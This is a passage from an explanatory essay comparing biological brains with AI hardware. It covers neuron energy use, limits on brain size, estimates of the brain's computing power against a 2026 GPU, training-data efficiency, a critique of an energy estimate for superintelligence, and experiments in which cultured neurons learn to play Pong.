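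The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold across the six species, but glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 and showed no trend with brain size. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, or 0.29 watts. This figure includes the energy used by glia, the cells that supply and clean up after neurons.

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power 0.86, and inferred that neurons in larger brains each use slightly more energy. Herculano-Houzel replied that this inference assumed a neuron density that her counts had shown to be wrong. A later review, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, accepts her result that energy use per neuron stays constant, and adds that neurons in large brains fire less often, which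 may partly explain it.

Six species of rodents and primates are too few to establish a law for all brains, and the average doesn't show how much regions differ. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about 80 per cent of our neurons. A billion cortical neurons use about 0.75 watts, so an engineer who grew 86 billion of them, as many neurons as in a whole human brain, should expect to need about 65 watts.

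A waking brain also seems to need nearly all the energy it gets. Herculano-Houzel infers this from anaesthesia, under which the brain's energy use falls by about 45 per cent and the person loses consciousness.

### A brain ten times larger

A primate-type brain with ten times as many neurons as ours would have about 860 billion neurons and weigh about 15 kilograms. At Herculano-Houzel's average rate, it would use 5,200 kilocalories a day (1.3 kilograms of glucose), or 250 watts. Scaling up the 17-watt estimate gives 170 watts.

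No primate could easily find that much food. Orangutans already spend four to five hours a day feeding and still lose weight when fruit is scarce. Herculano-Houzel estimates that doubling the neurons of an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would have required another 180 kilocalories a day, and she suggests that our ancestors could get this extra energy only after they learned to cook. A laboratory could easily supply 250 watts, about an eighth of what an electric kettle uses, although pumps and incubators would add to the total.

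The primate type matters because other brains grow much more in volume for the same increase in neurons. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, the volume of the cortex grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons in primates, but in rodents it grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.65. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would therefore need about 9 times the volume in a primate and 45 times the volume in a rodent.

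*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites calculations that heat and energy supply alone are unlikely to limit a brain until it is at least ten times the size of ours. Wiring is likely to become a limit much sooner.

### Why the wiring outgrows the brain

The neuroscientists Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species and found that the volume of white matter, W, rises faster than that of grey matter, G:

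W ∝ G^1.23

*Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) reports this law and explains it by geometry. The cortex is a sheet 2 to 4 millimetres thick, and its long connections have to run through the space underneath. If each piece of the sheet sends out the same number of fibres in any brain, and fibre length grows in proportion to the brain's width, and therefore to the cube root of its volume, then white matter grows as G × G^(1/3), or G^1.33. This is slightly faster than the measured rate.

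A brain with ten times the grey matter would need 17 times the white matter. In a middle-aged human, white matter has about 77 per cent of the volume of grey matter, so the larger brain would have about 1.3 times as much white matter as grey. The exponent relating white matter volume to grey matter volume depends on which animals are included. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans, which would still mean 15 times the white matter.

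Even with this growth, larger brains are less well connected. Connecting each of U units directly to every other would take U(U − 1) fibres, so ten times as many units would need about a hundred times as many fibres. Real brains avoid this by connecting most neurons only to their neighbours. Hofman estimates that each small processing module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal can travel between any two modules in about two steps. As primate brains grow, a smaller fraction of neurons communicate directly. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* describes this as a compromise in which brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

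Distance also causes delay. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds on thick fibres to more than 15 milliseconds on thin ones, according to Werbos and Wack. A brain with ten times the volume would be about 2.15 times as wide, so a 15-millisecond crossing would take 32 milliseconds.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. Speed in a sheathed axon rises roughly in proportion to its diameter. In a brain with ten times the volume, axons would be 2.15 times as long and would need to be 2.15 times as thick to keep the same crossing time. Each would occupy ten times the volume. If the brain also had ten times as many axons, its white matter would be a hundred times larger, which would widen the brain further and lengthen the delays again. A large brain must therefore have slower communication or regions that work more independently. Hofman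 suggests that this constraint may help explain why functions such as language tend to be concentrated in one half of the brain.

### The largest useful brain

Three estimates put the best size for a human-type brain at two to three times its present size of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Hofman's estimate is about 3,500. He extended the growth trends of living primates to larger brains and calculated how much room the cortex and its wiring would leave for the other parts, including the cerebellum and brainstem. Those parts would be largest in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and would shrink in bigger ones. At 8,750 there would be no room for them, so a brain of this type could not be ten times the size of ours.

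Hofman also describes two estimates by other researchers. Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a brain could process per second given its connections and the speed of its axons. They estimated that this capacity peaks at about twice the present brain volume, and that the human brain's capacity is only 20 to 30 per cent below the peak. Prothero and Sundsten estimated that the total area of the openings through which fibres leave the cortex's folds is greatest at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, deeper folding would make the cortex less well connected.

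These figures agree fairly well, but none of the three models measures intelligence. Hofman assumes that a brain stops gaining ability when the parts outside the cortex stop growing, which is plausible but untested. All three models also assume the brain's present design. They give good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be a human brain grown to several times its size, but they are much less informative about neural tissue that someone has arranged differently.

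### Elephants and pilot whales

The total number of neurons does not determine intelligence on its own. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but is not cleverer. About 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. One could therefore still argue that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons.

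Pilot whales suggest that doubling the number of neurons in the cortex is not enough to produce a superintelligence. Werbos and Wack cite a count of about 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale's cortex, more than twice the human number, yet pilot whales show no sign of surpassing us in most fields of thought. Their neurons may do different work from ours, because a whale's cortex is thinner and lacks the layer that receives most signals from the senses in land mammals. It would be wrong to conclude that whales are unintelligent, since nobody has recorded a whale's brain activity during complex behaviour, and tests based on language or arithmetic would miss abilities suited to life in the sea.

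Human neurons may be unusual. In nine of ten mammal species compared, larger neurons had more ion channels in each patch of membrane. Human neurons were the exception, with far fewer channels than expected for their size. Werbos and Wack suggest that this saves energy, which the human brain may spend on long-distance wiring instead. Herculano-Houzel's figures neither confirm nor rule this out, because her energy total for human neurons is close to the average for the six species. The branches of a human neuron can also respond more independently than those of other species, so one cell may do work that would otherwise take several.

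Learning also matters. Werbos and Wack point out that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century without any biological change in the brain.

### Algernon's law

"Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, is a proposed explanation for why evolution has not produced better brains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes it as the claim that any change to the human brain that evolution could have made but did not must be neutral or harmful to reproductive success. If so, and if intelligence helps people reproduce, a change that increases intelligence must either have some other disadvantage or be one that evolution could not have made.

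Brains show signs of strict energy economy. *Energy limitation as a selective pressure*, a review of animal sensory systems, describes how any capacity beyond what a fly needs steeply increases the energy its light-sensing cells use. Human neurons fire about 4 times a second on average, although according to Quanta Magazine they would transmit the most information at about 250. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its chemicals only about 20 per cent of the time. Both the low firing rate and the infrequent release make sense in terms of information per unit of energy, which is highest at fewer than 10 spikes a second.

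The law is weaker than it sounds because natural selection is only one part of evolution. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, points out that random changes also spread through populations and can leave inefficiencies. Selection can remove only so many slightly harmful mutations in each generation, so every human brain probably carries some. Evolution also could not reach designs that would require many useless intermediate steps.

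Engineers can also give a brain more power, cooling and nutrients than any animal could obtain, and they don't need its owner to survive in the wild and reproduce. They don't have to fit it through a birth canal either, though this may help less than expected. Hofman thinks birth didn't limit the size of the human brain, because babies can do more of their growing after they are born.

Giving neurons extra power to fire faster would also sacrifice much of the energy efficiency that made them attractive. Glucose use rises in proportion to the rate of spikes, and by Jamadar and colleagues' figures signalling takes about 70 per cent of grey matter's energy. If neurons fired 250 times a second instead of 4, grey matter would use about 44 times as much energy, assuming that the cells could survive it and still do anything useful.

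Artificial wires are more promising, since long connections limit the brain's size and use much of its energy. They would be faster than axons, and the *Overview* guesses that they would also carry more information and take up less space. It estimates that an implant would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on a person's problem-solving, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill neurons where they enter. Tissue grown around its electrodes from the start might avoid this injury, but it would still need the connections. If engineers could make those connections, they could link small pieces of tissue electronically, and Hofman's limit on a single brain would no longer apply to the whole system.

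## Brains and AI hardware compared

The brain runs on 20 watts, which is impressive only if a computer would need more power to do the same work. AI engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. The brain doesn't do arithmetic in countable steps, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

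Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the computation required. The mechanistic method counts what the cells do, as Cannell did when he multiplied the number of synapses by their spike rate and got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ steps a second. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Many earlier authors got similar numbers, but most did the same multiplication with different synapse counts and firing rates. If a spike involves far more computation than they assumed, their estimates are all too low.

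The functional method takes the computation used by a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which he scaled to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Other estimates of this kind range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what larger regions, such as the visual cortex, compute.

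The limit method gives an upper bound on how many operations the brain can perform per second. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most 7 × 10²¹ operations a second.

The communication method starts by counting the signals the brain sends each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies roughly 200 to 300 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to get 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. For some supercomputers, both the FLOP/s rating and the speed at passing signals through a large network are known. Applying the ratio between those two measures to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming the brain divides its resources between communication and arithmetic as those computers did.

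Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

### Why "the brain does an exaFLOP" is not a measurement

People often say the brain performs an exaFLOP, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Smirnova and colleagues used a figure of about this size when they compared the brain with the Frontier supercomputer. Such figures often come from estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which depends on how much detail the programmer chooses to copy. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes three of these estimates: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation that also tracks each cell's electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes the cells' chemistry.

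Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old steel bridge. An engineer might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but the steel bridge does not contain 100,000 bricks, and a better design might use fewer.

### A 2026 chip

We can compare these estimates with figures for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, an AI chip in full production in 2026. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of these chips, so each one uses 2,500 watts, including its share of the supporting equipment.

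| | Human brain | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 2,500 W |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Memory | 125 terabytes (Cannell's estimate) | 0.288 terabytes |

On these figures the brain does three or four times as many operations per joule. The comparison favors the chip because it uses the chip's peak rate for 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers the chip does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the brain's advantage grows to about 30 times. But the uncertainty about the brain is larger than either gap. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, so the chip could be much more efficient than the brain or much less.

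A single Rubin GPU exceeds 10¹⁵ operations a second, but its memory falls far short of 125 terabytes. Holding that much would take about 430 GPUs, which would use 1.1 megawatts, about 54,000 times the brain's power.

Reading the memory is a further problem. Each GPU can read 19.2 terabytes a second. Reading every stored weight once every 10 milliseconds, about the time of one step in the brain, would mean reading 12,500 terabytes a second, which would take 650 GPUs. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a program could instead read only the weights that a spike had reached, or roughly 60 terabytes a second. But those weights would be scattered across the memory, and computers are slow at fetching scattered data.

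Memory is a practical difficulty for brain simulation. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights of a simulated brain. He did not have that much, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step. The 40,000 GPUs of a 100-megawatt data centre now have 12,000 terabytes in total. Modern AI is limited by how quickly data can move between chips and memory as well as by peak arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's technical guide to the Rubin system.

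An AI model does not have to store as much as a brain, though. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the largest current models have about 5 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, these would fit on nine Rubin GPUs. The brain's larger memory is an advantage only if a mind needs that much.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware rises by about 40 per cent a year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate that today's kind of chip could still become about 200 times more efficient, which would take 16 years at that pace.

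### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 88,000 times as much. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of chip use by the chips' rated power of 700 watts. It doubled the result to account for other hardware, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and took three quarters of the total because chips seldom run at full power. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements about it were vague.

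The 3.5 megawatt-hours cover only the brain, which needs the rest of the body to stay alive and gain experience. A whole person at rest uses about five times as much energy as the brain, so counting the whole body reduces the ratio to about 18,000. The ratio would fall further if we counted the energy used to grow the person's food and run their school. The figure also leaves out the energy used by the enormous number of animals through which the brain evolved.

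The figure for Grok 4 is similarly incomplete. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

Copying changes the comparison more than any of this. Each person has to learn from scratch, whereas a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Divided among that many people, 310 gigawatt-hours would be 310 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in 15.5 hours.

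A trained model can use less energy than a brain doing the same task. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop it. A brain uses that much in less than two minutes, so if a person would need ten minutes to write the answer, the chatbot uses less energy. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more.

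### A data centre's worth of brains

xAI's data centre Colossus 2 was the largest in operation in September 2026, when Epoch AI put its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. By November it was second to a site at New Carlisle with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would run 47 million brains at 20 watts each.

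The 946 megawatts that could power 47 million brains would support only about 9 million people if the brains came with bodies. This figure is the equipment's maximum draw rather than its average use, and it excludes cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40 per cent at the peak. The 47 million brains would also be separate, so they would not be equivalent to one mind 47 million times as powerful.

If engineers filled the site with Rubin GPUs, it would hold about 380,000. Assuming a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the GPUs would match 13 million brains in arithmetic but fewer than 900 in memory. This balance suits a company serving one model to millions of users, but not a population of individuals, each with a lifetime of their own memories.

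The brain's low energy use is worth very little money. When the organisation ARC Prize tested people on a set of puzzle games, it paid them $115 for 90 minutes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calculates that their brains used 0.6 cents' worth of energy in that time, at the price of household electricity. A designer choosing between neurons and chips would therefore care about energy mainly when running very large numbers of minds.

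### Words heard and tokens read

The brain's lead is much clearer in how little data it needs to learn. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a study of small language models, estimates between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Many current models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). The most advanced train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The same essay assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is half a million times as large.

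However much data a model needs to become capable in the first place, it can learn something new quickly once trained. ARC Prize's games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human players were ordinary members of the public, and the games have fixed rules that are simpler than most real situations. Even so, the result shows that silicon doesn't always need more experience than neurons to master an unfamiliar task.

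### Where the data gap comes from

The gap in initial training could come from the material, from the way each system learns, or from what evolution built into the brain. Size and sensory experience might also contribute, since the brain has more synapses than any model has weights, and children see and touch things as well as hear words.

Size does not seem to be enough. Researchers describe a language model's error, L, with a formula in which N is its number of weights and D the amount of training text:

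L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could avoid, and A and B are constants. In a well-balanced model the two fractions are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could double without making the model worse. With β at about 0.28, a commonly used value, this would cut the text the model needs by a factor of about 12. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument and gets a factor of roughly 10. Either factor would close only a small part of a gap of tens or hundreds of thousands of times, though the formula describes only the kinds of model that researchers fitted it to.

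Sensory experience is also a weak explanation. Sights and sounds would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, by the essay's estimate, but people born blind miss most of this data and are no less intelligent.

Evolution gave children a head start, but the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to less than a gigabyte. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store more than 100,000 times as much, so most of what they hold must come from growth and experience. The genome does have room for a good layout, learning rules and signals about what to pay attention to. These may substitute for a great deal of data, because they narrow down what a learner will guess. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees that "1,2 -> 3" is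 allowed and has to say what else might be. A learner inclined to think in terms of the number line might guess "3,4 -> 5". The paper attributes the inefficiency of language models to starting without such inclinations, and argues that pretraining can supply them. GPT-6 Astra's quick learning in the games fits that argument.

Learning methods also affect how much data a model needs, and researchers can change them without changing the hardware. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person meets by adulthood. They made repeated passes over the text, discouraged the models from memorising it, made the models larger and combined the predictions of several. They project that, with enough computing power, this approach would match their standard method with about a fifth of the data. That saving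 would close little of the gap between models and people, but it would come entirely from better training on ordinary chips.

Frank found a difference in how learning itself develops. His model concerns the odds that a child says a particular word, meaning the chance that the child says it divided by the chance that the child does not. The odds grow with age t as

odds ∝ t^κ.

If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Among 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. Frank then trained GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and its κ stayed close to 1.

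The models learned from the same sort of speech as the children, and from a similar amount, so the difference must come from the learner or from experiences that a transcript leaves out. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and that they use words they already know to work out new ones. Software could copy this use of known words. The improvements in memory and speed may depend on how a brain grows, but they need not depend on neurons. The evidence comes from parents' reports and a statistical fit, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

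These studies show that models can use data much better while still running on silicon, which makes the material the least supported explanation. But none of the studies changes only the material. Experiments that compare cultured neurons with learning programs on the same task are a more direct test.

### Whether the economy belongs to the design or the cells

Researchers can use neuromorphic chips, which copy the brain's design in electronics, to test whether the brain's energy efficiency comes from its design rather than its cells. If it does, the chips should save energy too.

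Ordinary AI chips already use part of this design. Synapses are imprecise, and AI models can also work with imprecise numbers. The Rubin GPU does nearly nine times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, much as a brain uses only some of its synapses at once. NVIDIA projects that Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation when running one such model. This is a manufacturer's best case, but the whole improvement comes from design, including faster memory and better connections between chips.

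Memory is the harder problem for neuromorphic engineers. By the estimates above, the brain holds about 54,000 times as much memory per watt as a Rubin GPU with its supporting equipment. A chip that held 100 terabytes of weights beside its arithmetic units and ran on tens of watts would show that the brain's efficiency does not depend on living cells. If a chip with this layout still used kilowatts, that would suggest that synapses themselves are unusually efficient devices.

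### The Erasi estimate

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes a superintelligence highly unlikely on present-day chips. They calculate its power with what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the brain's power consumption, estimated at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them.

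The result depends almost entirely on f, which they estimate from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, which scales up to 2.7 gigawatts for the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain. They put this at 9 × 10⁸ times the brain's power, although 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only about 2 × 10⁸. The simulation also ran 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 to get f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

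The calculation uses all 8 billion people for G, because human achievements depend on cooperation, and sets s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's output. A machine that only has to surpass a single brain would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The inputs are very uncertain. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint by Stiefel and Coggan, uses a G of 8 million and a slowdown of 300,000, which makes the main result a hundred times smaller. Its most optimistic case is 10¹³ watts.

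A more serious objection is that a capable agent does not have to simulate a brain. Adding two numbers takes far less computing power than simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom. The Blue Brain project tried to reproduce the biology of neurons, so its energy use reflects the demands of detailed simulation rather than those of thinking.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" and that highly simplified neurons will not be enough. They do not measure that amount independently, and instead treat the simulation's workload as a lower bound. This is the mistake in Carlsmith's bridge example, made worse because they count every biological detail they simulate.

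Existing AI is strong evidence against their premise. According to Ostrovsky, all the AI computing in the world used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, less than a ten-thousandth of the power the equation gives for a machine that surpasses one person. GPT-6 Astra used a small share of those gigawatts to outperform typical people at learning new games, and it is built from the kind of simplified artificial neurons that Stiefel and Coggan consider inadequate. Astra is not a superintelligence, but its performance shows that advanced abilities do not require a biological simulation.

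Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a Rubin system running at its peak rate needs about 70 watts, and three times that is roughly 210 watts. If the machine also needs the brain's 125 terabytes of memory, the figure rises to about 3 megawatts. Even at 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, the figure would be about 210 megawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2. Real programs seldom reach a chip's peak rate, so the true figures would be several times higher. They would still be millions of times below the Erasi estimate in the first two cases and hundreds of thousands of times below it in the third.

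## Experiments on flat cultures of neurons

Researchers can have a dish of neurons and a small learning program play the same simple game for the same number of turns, and they can control what each one receives. This comparison is easier to interpret than one between a child and a language model, which differ in too many ways to show what the material contributes. The dish and the program still learn by different methods, so the material is not the only difference between them. Researchers can also use these experiments to check whether neurons outside a brain learn at all.

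*Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the early 2000s, when Shahaf and Marom showed that feedback could change how a culture of cortical neurons responds. DeMarse and colleagues soon connected cultures to tasks outside the dish. For most of the next two decades, laboratories used these cultures to steer real or simulated robots.

### The closed loop

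Most of these experiments repeat one cycle many times. Take a culture playing a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball:

1. Software encodes the state of the game as electrical pulses. The choice of electrode can represent the ball's height, and the pulse rate its distance.
2. The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and activity spreads through the culture's synapses.
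3. Software decodes the response by counting spikes in regions of the chip that the experimenters chose beforehand. More spikes in one region move the paddle up, and more in another move it down.
4. The culture receives feedback. If the paddle meets the ball, the electrodes deliver a short, ordered burst. If it misses, they deliver pulses at random places and times.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write one pass through the first three steps as

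y = d(b(e(x))).

Here x is the situation, e the encoding, b the culture's response, d the decoding and y the action. The software keeps e and d fixed during play, so any improvement should come from a change in b, how the cells respond.

To train an artificial network, a program calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight. Nobody can do this to the synapses in a dish, so the cells have to adjust their own synapses in response to feedback.

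The best-known Pong experiment was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If the theory is right, neurons should settle into whatever activity avoids the random pulses. The researchers also mention a more conventional explanation for the learning, that fast, ordered bursts stabilise the connections behind a successful move while random pulses disrupt other connections.

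### DishBrain

The DishBrain experiment is the founding result of the field in its present form. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that Cortical Labs built with several universities. The team placed about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million human cells grown from stem cells, on a chip with 26,000 electrodes. The hardware could record from 1,024 electrodes at a time, but the team could separately control stimulation through only 8.

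Those 8 electrodes represented the ball's height relative to the paddle. The pulse rate rose from 4 a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 a second when it reached the paddle's side. After a hit, all 8 electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received random pulses at twice the usual voltage for four seconds, then no pulses for four seconds, followed by a new serve.

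The main measure was the average number of hits in a rally. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15:

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Change in hits per rally |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | increase (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | increase (t = 10.44) |
| Neurons that received no signals about the game (20 cultures) | 42 | no significant change |
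| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells (6 chips) | 80 | no significant change |
| Random numbers in software (3 runs) | 38 | no significant change |

The t values measure how clearly an improvement stands out from the variation between sessions. If the tests paired the two parts of each session, we can find the effect size by dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions. Calculated this way, the average improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations of the change between the two parts for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human neurons. These are respectable effects, but many individual sessions would have shown little or no gain.

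The probabilities the paper gives for these results, such as 4 in 10¹⁹ for the human cells, overstate the certainty. The calculation assumes that the sessions were independent, but the 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures. The human cultures also started out playing worse than the cell-free chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Both kinds of neurons still finished ahead of every control group.

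Other checks support the claim that the neurons learned. Human kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, showed no improvement. The random-number program moved the paddle more than the neurons did but didn't hit the ball more often, so extra paddle movement does not explain the result. In early trials the system had sometimes mistaken its own pulses for spikes, which may have made empty chips seem to play. The team fixed this by ignoring the motor recordings whenever the software sent a pulse.

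A further 486 sessions tested the feedback. In one version, silence replaced the ordered and random pulses. In another, the culture got no feedback and the ball bounced on after a miss, though signals about its position continued. Only the cultures that got ordered and random pulses improved significantly over a session. Those that got silence did better than those that got no feedback, so position signals alone were not enough.

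The results fit the free energy principle only loosely. As the theory predicted, the culture's activity became more disordered after random pulses, but it became even more disordered after silence, though the cells learned less from silence than from the pulses. Kagan and colleagues say their evidence supports the theory but is not conclusive.

The cultures also seemed to start again in each session, with no robust improvement from day to day. The team attributes this to its use of cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory. To accumulate knowledge, a biological computer would need other cell types, a different structure or an electronic memory.

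### The argument over "sentience"

The paper concluded that a single layer of neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers disputed this central claim in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and accused the original team of overselling the work and leaving out earlier studies.

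The team replied that it had used "sentience" in a narrow, technical sense. The 2022 paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feeling. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues added that researchers had already published at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that their usage agreed with many of them. They conceded that their introduction had not cited the earlier studies, blamed a lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

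The definition removes the objection that the term was undefined, but it makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. A computer program that adjusts its weights in response to its inputs would seem to meet it too. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, and a score at Pong is not evidence of that. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gives journalists scientists' reactions to new research, described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

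The experimental result does not depend on the disputed words. Neurons in a dish changed their activity within minutes in a way that improved a score, but only when feedback depended on that activity. The game existed only in the software, and the same pulses and spikes could have represented many other tasks with the same structure.

### Seventy rallies

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a culture that learns in twenty minutes learns faster than a machine. It compares DishBrain sessions with three standard methods of deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns from rewards by trial and error. The methods are Deep Q-Network (DQN), Advantage Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization.

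A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each program played 70. The researchers trained every program 150 times from different random starting points and compared the averages with those from 174 human-cell and 110 mouse-cell sessions. The cultures averaged more hits per rally than any of the three programs, and only their averages rose significantly between the first 5 minutes and the last 15.

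"Sample efficient" therefore meant only that the cultures played better after 70 rallies than three particular programs that had started with random weights. When the researchers let the programs continue for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. At DishBrain's pace, 10,000 rallies would take about 48 hours, and its cells did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half. Nobody knows whether a culture would have kept improving over that many rallies.

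The programs also received different information. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave them three kinds of input, partly to make sure that a large input was not slowing them down:

- an image of the game, 40 pixels by 40;
- the coordinates of the ball and paddle;
- the ball's position alone, in a format modelled on the pulses the cultures received.

The image contained far more detail than 8 electrodes could deliver, but a program has to learn how to interpret it. The simpler inputs left out useful information. As the paper describes it, the program with coordinates received only their changes since the previous frame, which reveal the ball's motion but not its position. The program with the ball's position did not receive the paddle's position, whereas the cultures' electrodes represented the ball's height relative to the paddle, which is enough to decide which way to move. Both simpler programs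 also had no hidden layer, the part of an artificial network that lets it combine inputs in complicated ways.

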